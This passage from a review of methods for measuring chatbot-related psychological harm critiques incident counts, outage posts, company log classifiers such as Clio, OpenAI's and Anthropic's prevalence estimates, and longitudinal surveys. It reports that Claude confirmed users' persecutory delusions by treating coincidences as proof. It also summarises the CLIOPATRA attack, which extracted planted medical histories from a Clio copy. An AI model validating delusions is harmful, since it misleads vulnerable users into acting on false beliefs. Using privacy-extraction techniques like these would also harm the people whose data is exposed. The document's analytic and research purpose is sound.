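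The direction of change is more credible than the totals. OpenAI measured bad responses in deliberately challenging conversations, so applying those rates to all such conversations probably overstates the harm. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. These errors would largely cancel out in a comparison between years if they stayed about the same. The incident databases add almost nothing to these estimates beyond a minimum count, and the team concludes that measuring harm this private requires surveys and data from companies.

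Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, start from the incident counts and try to correct them. Their first correction deals with delay. Databases add many incidents weeks or months after they happen, so the latest months always look quieter than they were. The correction has five steps:

1. For each report, subtract the date of the incident from the date of the report to get the delay.
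2. Discard impossible or extreme values, meaning negative delays and those over five years. These typically make up 8% to 13% of records.
3. From the remaining delays, estimate what share of incidents have usually entered the database after one month, two months and so on.
4. Choose how many recent months to correct, using the time by which 95% of reports have usually arrived. The team used six months for self-driving cars and four for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).
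5. Divide each recent month's count by the share that should have arrived by now. For deepfakes, the team capped the increase at five times the recorded count.

Suppose a database of chatbot incidents looks like this at the end of November:

| Month | Incidents recorded so far | Share usually recorded by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 19 | 95% | 20 |
| October | 16 | 80% | 20 |
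| November | 10 | 50% | 20 |

The corrected counts are flat, although the raw counts seem to show that incidents have halved. The correction assumes that reporting delays stay stable, but a burst of publicity can shorten them. It also needs a date for each incident, which is hard to establish when harm builds up slowly. Fewer than half of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed included a month of onset. The correction also cannot recover cases that nobody reports, which probably include most subclinical harm.

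After correcting for delay, Abraham and colleagues divide the counts by a measure of exposure. For self-driving cars in California, 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles gives 1.67 per million miles. A chatbot equivalent might be incidents per million users per week or per million hours of conversation, but outsiders rarely have the usage figures. For deepfakes, they also adjust for media attention, measured by Google searches. This can remove a false rise caused by publicity, but it can also remove a real one, because more harm would attract more attention.

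California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so the team could compare the news-based counts with a nearly complete record. The monthly counts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.123). When the team used each series to classify every month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two classifications agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.062). In October 2023, the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to near zero, but the news-based count rose because journalists were writing about the accident.

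Abraham and colleagues conclude that their statistical corrections cannot establish risk on their own. They propose that expert panels use the corrections alongside other knowledge to judge what phase a harm has reached. This is a sensible use of weak data, but chatbots have no compulsory record to check the panel's judgments against. News coverage probably distorts counts of chatbot harm even more, because a story about one user can prompt others to recognise their own experience and report it.

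### Posts during outages

A chatbot outage prompts many users to post at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute studied a Character.AI forum on Reddit that had around 2.5 million members. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour, but the rate rose more than thirtyfold during one outage in June. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some reported disrupted sleep or neglected responsibilities.

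These posts bear directly on one part of the definition of emotional dependence, distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Users do not choose when a service fails, so a sudden rise in distress during an outage is unlikely to reflect unrelated troubles in their lives. But a surge in posts does not give the share of users who were distressed. Even if a different member wrote each of the roughly 1,000 posts in the busiest hour, they would be only 0.04% of the membership. Some may only have been asking whether the site was down, and distressed users who did not post would be missing. Outages are also too short to show lasting harm. The study of teenagers by Namvarpour and colleagues offers slightly better evidence of that, since some who tried to quit Character.AI described feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without it.

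Permanent changes to a chatbot can have longer-lasting effects. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected and grieved, even though they knew it was not human. They then stopped using it.

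Do, Yuan and colleagues (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026) looked for such reactions on a larger scale. They identified 30 occasions when companies shut down, restricted or altered chatbots that people used for companionship, and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. They used the previous 90 days and three unaffected forums to estimate how people would have written without the change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards, and several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed features that sustained the relationship.

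The comparison forums make this stronger evidence than a count of complaints, but the choice of events probably exaggerates the typical effect. The team included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction to it, except when users lost access to a companion entirely. The results also describe forums, not individuals. A forum's posts can show more distress on average because contented members stop posting, even if nobody feels worse.

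A planned change to a chatbot service would allow a better study. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). If the service is to close or change substantially, researchers could recruit a random sample of its users beforehand and ask them about their mood, sleep and friendships before the change and for several months after. They could then report what share of users became distressed and for how long, including those who would never have posted about it.

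## What do classifiers find in conversation logs?

Chatbot companies have records of conversations with people who would never post on a forum, see a therapist or answer a survey. They can draw a random sample of these conversations and have a log classifier rate each one for signs of harm. Only OpenAI, in October 2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2026, appear to have published rates found this way. Their samples are far larger than those of any survey or clinic. But logs cover only the conversation, and much of what matters to a person's mood, friendships and sleep happens afterwards.

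### Counting without reading

Chat logs contain medical, sexual and legal secrets, and there are far too many for people to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to analyse them with language models instead. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
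2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

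Researchers at the company see only the clusters that remain after filtering. To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat such a study every month.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 (7%). A larger model rated each of these on seven scales as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". If it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred. It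 then described the relevant behaviour, and Clio clustered the descriptions. The team published the rates and a selection of cluster summaries, with short illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words.

### What Clio hides and what it exposes

Clio hides individual conversations from researchers, along with anything that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. Because of these protections, Clio does not support analysis by geography, so researchers can't use it to calculate a rate for one country. It also drops patterns that only a few accounts share, which is a drawback for studying rare harm. Omitting these patterns should not affect the percentages in the Claude study, which count individually rated conversations, but the study's descriptions leave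 out unusual cases.

Clio's privacy protection is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in the data of a local copy of Clio and got it to reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, Clio skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A company could therefore follow up a worrying pattern with the people concerned, but only by giving up the privacy that makes the research version acceptable.

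### What the Claude study found

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential harm. They asked whether a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs (reality distortion), with moral judgements that are not really the user's own (value judgement distortion), or with actions that conflict with the user's values (action distortion). Four more scales cover conditions that might make such harm more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates per conversation:

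| Scale | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
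| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI completely | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

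Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In one typical cluster, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or the police were targeting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users' stories grew more elaborate. The severe vulnerability rate reflects users' circumstances, whether or not Claude made those circumstances worse.

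Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's summary chart shows about 9.5%). The rate was below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on what people use Claude for. If the rate were 8% in conversations about relationships and 0.5% in all others, a service where 5% of conversations concern relationships would have an overall rate of 0.9%, and one where 60% do would have a rate of 5%, even if both ran the same model. For this reason alone, the Claude figures are a poor guide to companion apps.

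Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018% (about 270), users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Signs of actual distortion appeared in about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and in about a fiftieth of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential.

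None of these rates measures the share of people affected. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Those could involve 76,000 people or a much smaller number who return several times a day. If every user had 20 conversations a week and such cases occurred at random, 1.5% of users would encounter one each week. If a few users accounted for most of the cases, the share would be far smaller. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it does not link conversations to one another.

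### How reliable are the ratings?

The team checked the larger model against a person's ratings of 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. According to the main text, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the person's. This is a weak test because each scale has only four levels. Random ratings would fall within one level 62.5% of the time if all four levels were equally common. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. In ordinary traffic, where fewer than one conversation in 1,000 has severe reality distortion potential, that program would score above 99.9% on that scale without distinguishing between any of the conversations.

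The rate of exact agreement, 74%, is more informative. Of the 350 ratings, about 260 matched, 77 were one level off and 13 were further off. The within-one-level test counts one-level errors as successes, but they can substantially change the severe rate, because moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If the model rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, it would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, which is more than half of the published 0.076%.

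Only one person rated the 50 conversations, so the check does not show how often two raters would have agreed. The team deliberately included many severe cases, which makes sense for testing whether the model recognises them, but 50 conversations are far too few to establish the very low false alarm rate needed to measure a rare condition. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives a broad picture rather than high-precision estimates. The narrow confidence interval around the rate of actual reality distortion (0.045% to 0.052%) reflects only sampling error.

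The screening step loses relatively few cases. The team ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screen discarded 78% of all the conversations and 12% of those in which the larger model found anything moderate or severe. If it lost the same 12% of severe reality distortion cases in the main study, the true count would be about 1,300 instead of 1,140, and the rate 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

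This correction may be too small. The screen discarded 93% of conversations in the main study, so it may also have lost more of the relevant ones. A conversation counts as relevant only if the larger model flagged it, so a case that both models overlook is neither a hit nor a miss. The screen also lost a larger share of mild cases than of moderate and severe ones, so the mild rates are probably the most understated. However, a discarded conversation can't become a false alarm, which probably makes the severe rates more accurate.

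### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI counted users as well as messages. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it published estimates for suicidal planning and emotional attachment. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The percentages then correspond to these numbers of people:

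| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The suicide figures also use two definitions, with the share of users covering only explicit signs of planning or intent and the share of messages including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

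OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week is compatible with very different yearly totals. If the same people showed it every week, the yearly total would also be 0.15%, which would suggest a small group with a lasting problem. If each affected person showed it in only one week, the total would approach 8% of a stable group of users, which would suggest many people having an unusually bad week. OpenAI could tell these patterns apart by following the same accounts over time, but it published only the weekly figure.

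OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change figures this low. It did not publish its detection system's sensitivity or specificity with the figures, so outsiders cannot correct them for classification errors.

The announcement also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They did not judge whether the user was psychotic, suicidal or overly attached. Agreement of 71% to 77% is modest, because some of it would occur by chance. If two clinicians each rejected half of the responses at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so agreement of 74% would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. If each rejected a fifth,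 they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be 0.19. Clinicians might agree more or less often about a user's state of mind, but OpenAI has not reported any such figure.

No company appears to have published newer estimates of this kind for its users. A later OpenAI update describes both a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact and tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests can show whether a model responds better than its predecessor, but they don't measure how many users are in trouble.

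### Who decides what counts

In both studies, the company that sells the chatbot helped choose which harms to look for and set the thresholds. OpenAI's definitions cover isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania, but it published a rate only for possible emergencies. The category without a published rate is much closer to subclinical harm. OpenAI also gave no figure for ordinary depression, saying its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form.

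Anthropic's definitions are broader and focus more on autonomy than wellbeing. Claude can get a "mild" rating for reality distortion potential by failing to correct a mistaken statistic. In one cluster rated moderate for action distortion potential, users had Claude write whole news articles for online platforms and told it to avoid detection as AI text. This may be bad for readers, but it's hard to see how it harms the users' mental health. Using the table's "mild" column as a count of mild psychological harm would therefore overestimate the harm.

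Anthropic published its full rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own logs, and critics could change a definition and see how the results change. Outsiders can do much less with OpenAI's percentages. In spring 2026, Anthropic also let three outside institutions design and run their own studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's account of the pilot, Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May, and METR, which evaluates AI models, studied a similar number of coding sessions. Outside teams can ask questions that a company might prefer to avoid, but Anthropic paid for the runs and reviewed every cluster before releasing it, so the arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill.

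### What happens outside the conversation

Suppose a man sends his sister an angry message that Claude drafted, and she stops speaking to him. The study could detect his regret only if he expressed it in the same conversation. Otherwise, the log contains only a request for help and a satisfied reply. If he complained of loneliness in a new chat the next day, that would appear as an unrelated case of vulnerability.

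Sharma and colleagues reasonably conclude that their rates of actual harm are probably too low, but false positives would raise those rates. The team adjusted its instructions for detecting actual harm until they worked, but had only a handful of real examples to test them on. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, these errors would make up half of the reported cases. The team also found no cases in which a user had actually adopted Claude's moral judgements in place of their own. It had no real example on which to test that classifier, so finding no cases is weak evidence that there were none.

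User ratings do not reliably identify harmful conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear much less from users who had become convinced of a conspiracy than from users who regretted sending a text message.

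Researchers also can't tell from a log how a user would have fared without the chatbot. In most clusters with reality distortion potential, the user already had a suspicion, asked the chatbot to confirm it and built on the answer. Some of these users would have found confirmation elsewhere or held on to the suspicion without it.

### Fiction and role-play

People write a great deal of fiction with chatbots, and classifiers have trouble labeling it correctly. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. A separate model rated a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes as concerning, but the classifiers flagged only 31% of its conversations.

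The model in the Claude study was instructed to ignore deliberate role-play when rating reality distortion potential, but fiction still affected other scales. One cluster of users rated moderately vulnerable had conversations made up of long stories about characters who harm themselves or think about suicide. Two of these users briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma, while the personal meaning was unclear for the rest. Counting all of these users overstates vulnerability, but excluding them all would miss people who find it easier to confide through a character.

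The authority projection scale had a similar problem. It was meant to find users who submit to the AI, but it also flagged users who made the AI submit to them and call them "Master". This may partly explain why severe cases outnumber moderate ones on that scale, while the other six scales show the reverse. Titles such as "Master" sound extreme and are easy for a model to detect, but they may be part of a game.

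### When definitions or samples change

Log studies are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If its figure for heightened attachment fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, outsiders would not know whether users had become less attached or the definition had become stricter. OpenAI could solve this by applying the old and new definitions to the same sample and publishing both results.

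Sharma and colleagues applied one set of definitions to conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

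Changes in who gives ratings might explain the rise in the share of rated conversations with distortion potential. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations have distortion potential and 50 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves the complaints, 5 of the remaining 75 have distortion potential, so the share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number of such conversations is unchanged. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to share personal troubles. They do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

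### Detecting overreliance in companion chats

In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 donated conversations with Replika and Character.AI without a company's help. The sample is tiny compared with Anthropic's, but the team could read the conversations in full. They drew up a list of 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance from earlier research, and a separate list of 35 kinds of relational harm. Three to five people labelled each conversation turn by turn. Distress counted as harm only if it was linked to the chatbot, so a user who merely told Replika about a bad day at work did not qualify. Companies would do well to apply the same rule in their classifiers.

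The most common behaviour behind the headline figure of 63.2%, found in 58 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included asking it about its life as a spy. Behaviours much closer to emotional dependence, as defined here, were rarer. Only five conversations contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to other people, and only one showed a compulsive return to the chatbot. Many conversations showed a few signs of overreliance, but 61% of all the turns with such signs came from just five conversations.

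The team then tested whether language models could find the same behaviours. They ran three openly available models on their own computers so that no private conversation went to an AI company. For each behaviour, they calculated an F1 score, which combines sensitivity (recall) with positive predictive value (precision) and has a maximum of 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions scored 0.70 or more. The two failures were the statements about not needing other people and the compulsive return, which no combination ever detected. The detectors worked on trust, affection and self-disclosure, but failed on the clearest signs that a chatbot was displacing the rest of someone's life. The two missed behaviours had only six examples between them, so the failures may reflect bad luck as much as a real weakness.

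The scores for the other 12 are also higher than they would be in ordinary use. The test sets contained one true case for every four non-cases, but most behaviours are much rarer than that. The label for emotional dependence, which covers seeking comfort or support from the chatbot, applied to 178 of 12,726 user turns, or 1.4%. The best detector for it had an F1 score of 0.78. If its precision and recall were equal, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the non-cases. At that rate, it would flag about 820 turns in the whole collection, and only 140 of them, or 17%, would be correct. The true figure is probably higher, because the team drew half of the non-cases from turns that showed other signs of overreliance, which are easy to mistake for true cases. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues rightly warn against reading their scores as precision in real use. They also compared many combinations for each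 behaviour and reported the best score from the same data, which inflates the results.

The donated chats are better at showing how harm can arise than whether it lasts. When one man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, it asked for his name, and he was furious and heartbroken that it wasn't listening. Another user was sad that her companion no longer sent the poems and flowers it once had. The study counts both cases as relational harm, but the man's anger might have passed within minutes. Half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. Role-play was a problem here too, since one of the 12 conversations with harm centred on an imaginary breakup even though the team had excluded pure fiction.

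### What companion apps have to publish

Donated chats matter so much because the companies behind Replika and Character.AI do not appear to have published comparable rates, even though they hold the conversations in which emotional dependence is most likely to occur. The published log studies therefore cover only assistant chatbots. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% or Anthropic's 1 in 1,200 to companion apps would be a guess that probably underestimates the rate.

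California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, will force some disclosure. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, beginning on July 1, 2027. Each report must contain three things:

- the number of times in the previous calendar year that the operator referred users to a crisis service
- its procedures for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
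- its procedures for preventing the chatbot from engaging with users about suicidal thoughts or actions

The reports must not include personal information, and the office must publish the data on its website. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it may also cover some assistant chatbots.

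These reports will not measure subclinical harm, because operators do not have to count loneliness, dependence, lost sleep or false beliefs. They will not give a rate of suicidal crises either. An operator whose app offers a helpline number at every mention of death will report more referrals than one whose app waits for an explicit plan, and one user may receive dozens. The law also does not require operators to state how many users they have. An app with 20 million users and 50,000 referrals has 2.5 referrals per 1,000 users, while an app with one million users and 10,000 referrals has 10, but the first would look more dangerous if only the referrals were reported. California could fix much of this by also requiring operators to report the number of active users, the number of different people who received a referral, and the rule that triggers one.

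## What happens to users followed over months?

Researchers have to go back to the same people to find out whether someone who confided in a chatbot in January was worse off by July. California's referral counts and the companies' log studies can't show this.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely in January and 220 are lonely in July. If researchers survey different people each time, they can see only a rise of two percentage points. If they survey the same people, they might find that 60 of the original 200 recovered and 80 of the other 800 became lonely. The incidence over six months would then be 10%, five times the change in prevalence. Researchers could also check how those 80 people were using chatbots in January, before they became lonely.

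### Separating a person's own change from differences between people

Imagine that Ana is always fairly lonely and talks to a chatbot every evening, while Ben is never lonely and never uses one. A study of people like them would find a strong correlation between chatbot use and loneliness in every wave (round of the survey), even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A within-person lagged model is designed to remove such stable differences:

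1. It estimates each person's usual level of chatbot use and of loneliness across all the waves.
2. It treats each answer as a departure from that person's usual level.
3. It tests whether people who used chatbots more than usual in one wave were lonelier than usual in the next, allowing for how lonely they already were. It also tests the reverse.

Ana and Ben don't affect the result if neither of them changes. If Ana doubles her use in May and is lonelier than usual in September, her data count as evidence that use came first. Temperament and long-term illness can't explain this pattern if they stay constant, but a breakup in April could. The model needs at least three waves of data to distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary change.

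*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults completed at least one survey. Of these, 979 completed all four, 466 completed three, and the rest, about a third, completed one or two. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example for company or advice on life decisions.

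People who reported more social chatbot use tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, and people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more later. Both results rest on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. Measurement error could also produce this pattern. Suppose loneliness in May makes people use chatbots more and also tends to persist until September. If a single question measures loneliness in May poorly, the model cannot fully adjust for it, and chatbot use in May will predict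 loneliness in September even if chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. A broader measure would be less prone to this error. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

They also asked about major life events. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, so breakups are a less likely explanation for the link between the two. Slower changes, such as a fading friendship or returning depression, could still affect both.

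*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a Japanese study that distinguished more kinds of use, followed 3,533 adults for six months and tested whether changes in their ChatGPT use were associated with changes in their wellbeing. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice more were lonelier, and their loneliness was in turn linked to lower wellbeing. This indirect link did not appear in the changes over six months. The paper suggests that the effects may be short-term, but the same result would appear if lonelier people were already more inclined to ask for advice.

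Programming was the only use that the study linked to declining wellbeing over time, and loneliness did not account for the link. Pressure at work or college could be the reason, as it could for the Chinese students who programmed with AI. The link could also be due to chance, because testing seven unrelated uses at the usual 5% threshold gives at least one false positive about 30% of the time without a correction for the number of tests.

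### What two surveys a year apart can show

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest follow-up of companion chatbot users, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured wellbeing with six questions on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. Another scale measured how intensely people used the app and how attached they were to it. Much of the team had previously linked companionship use to lower wellbeing in a survey taken at a single point in time, which Stanford HAI covered in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

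Intense users at the first survey tended to be intense users a year later (standardised coefficient 0.42). Earlier intensity had no significant direct link to later wellbeing after adjustment for earlier wellbeing and current use (−0.03). But people whose intensity at follow-up was one standard deviation higher had wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. They also spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), which accounted for part of the link between current use and lower wellbeing.

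Zhang and colleagues read this as support for displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured current use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey. If people became depressed in month nine, then saw fewer friends, felt worse and chatted more by month twelve, the coefficients would look much the same. The team also simulated use at points between the two surveys. The link with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated values drew more on the first survey, the only one that clearly came before the outcome.

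About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up (108 people) had stopped, and the team set their engagement at that point to zero. The paper describes them once as having left Character.AI and once as no longer using chatbots. If only the first description is right, anyone who had moved to ChatGPT for company would be wrongly scored as zero. Among the 331 who carried on, the link between current intensity and wellbeing was somewhat stronger (−0.12).

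### Comparing Replika users with similar people

Surveys that include only chatbot users cannot show how much their wellbeing would have changed without the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, make this point about an earlier ChatGPT trial. Loneliness fell over time in every group, but all the groups used the chatbot, so the fall could have been a trend in the wider population.

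In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit by phrases such as "my Replika". They collected everything each user had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

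The team first used matching to make the groups similar. A statistical model used each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and expressions of distress to estimate their probability of being a Replika user. The team then compared people with similar probabilities and dropped those without enough counterparts, which left 1,984 Replika users. Matching can balance only what the researchers measure, and their data would not include a bereavement that someone never mentioned on Reddit.

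The team then ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among users. If the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 2.0% to 2.8% among Replika users and from 1.5% to 1.7% among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika, an assumption known as parallel trends. To test this assumption, the team checked whether the groups' curves moved together in the year before.

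Expressions of loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the three comparison groups, and expressions of suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points. In a separate calculation of relative differences, expressions of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher among Replika users. The relative figures look more alarming because such posts are uncommon.

The difference in loneliness arose mostly because expressions of loneliness fell substantially in the comparison groups but barely changed among Replika users. Replika may have prevented a similar fall among its users, but matching can create this pattern by itself. Suppose Replika users typically express loneliness in 2% of their posts and other people in 1%. To find good matches, researchers must pick other people who had an unusually lonely year. Many will drift back towards 1% the next year, and the analysis will show a harmful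 effect even though nobody's usual level has changed. The groups' similar curves before adoption do not rule this out, because the matching helped make them similar.

The adoption date is also uncertain, because someone may use Replika for months before posting about it, and may post because something has gone wrong. Their posts in Replika forums then become part of the data, and a classifier could count "I was so lonely before I met my Rep" as an expression of loneliness. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured causes and that people who post about Replika are probably more involved with it than other users.

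### Who drops out

People may leave a study because they feel too low to answer, which makes harm look less common than it is, or because they have recovered and lost interest, which makes it look more common. Both may happen in the same study.

In the Character.AI study, 63% of participants did not return. Most had no opportunity to, because about 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, where the team had recruited them. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 people the team could still reach took part. The main uncertainty is therefore why the others left Prolific. Some may have found a better job, and others may have become too unwell to do surveys.

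People with higher wellbeing or more intense use at the first survey were less likely to return for the second. The odds of returning were about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing and about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intense use. The drop in mean life satisfaction from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second is therefore misleading, because the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who were less happy to begin with.

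Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this bias with a Heckman correction, a method from economics for samples in which some outcomes are missing for a reason:

1. Using all 1,182 people, estimate each person's probability of returning from their first answers and from the number of tasks they had previously completed on Prolific.
2. For each person who returned, calculate a number called the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger the less likely they were to return.
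3. Add this number to the model that predicts wellbeing.

Suppose that unmeasured good luck makes people both happier and more willing to answer surveys. Someone who returns despite having only a 10% chance of doing so has probably had such luck, while someone with a 90% chance would probably have returned without it. If the unlikely returners are happier than the rest of the model predicts, the correction attributes the extra happiness to selection and adjusts the other estimates accordingly.

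The method needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome to work reliably. The best candidate is the number of Prolific tasks a person has completed, which was the strongest predictor of returning. But people who complete thousands of online tasks may also be short of money or spend most of the day at home, and either could affect their wellbeing. The method also assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on wellbeing jointly follow a bell curve, which nobody can fully check because the missing people's outcomes are unknown.

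In the main wellbeing model, the added number had a coefficient of only 0.01, so either dropout caused little bias or the correction failed to detect it. The number was more strongly related to time spent with people, which was higher among those least likely to return. This could be a sign of selection, or frequent survey-takers may simply see fewer people. Zhang and colleagues accept that the correction cannot eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

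### New users and changing chatbots

Participants in the Character.AI study had to have used the app for more than a month and talked with at least three characters. Half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore excluded people who found the app upsetting and left in the first week, as well as people who were content after a brief try.

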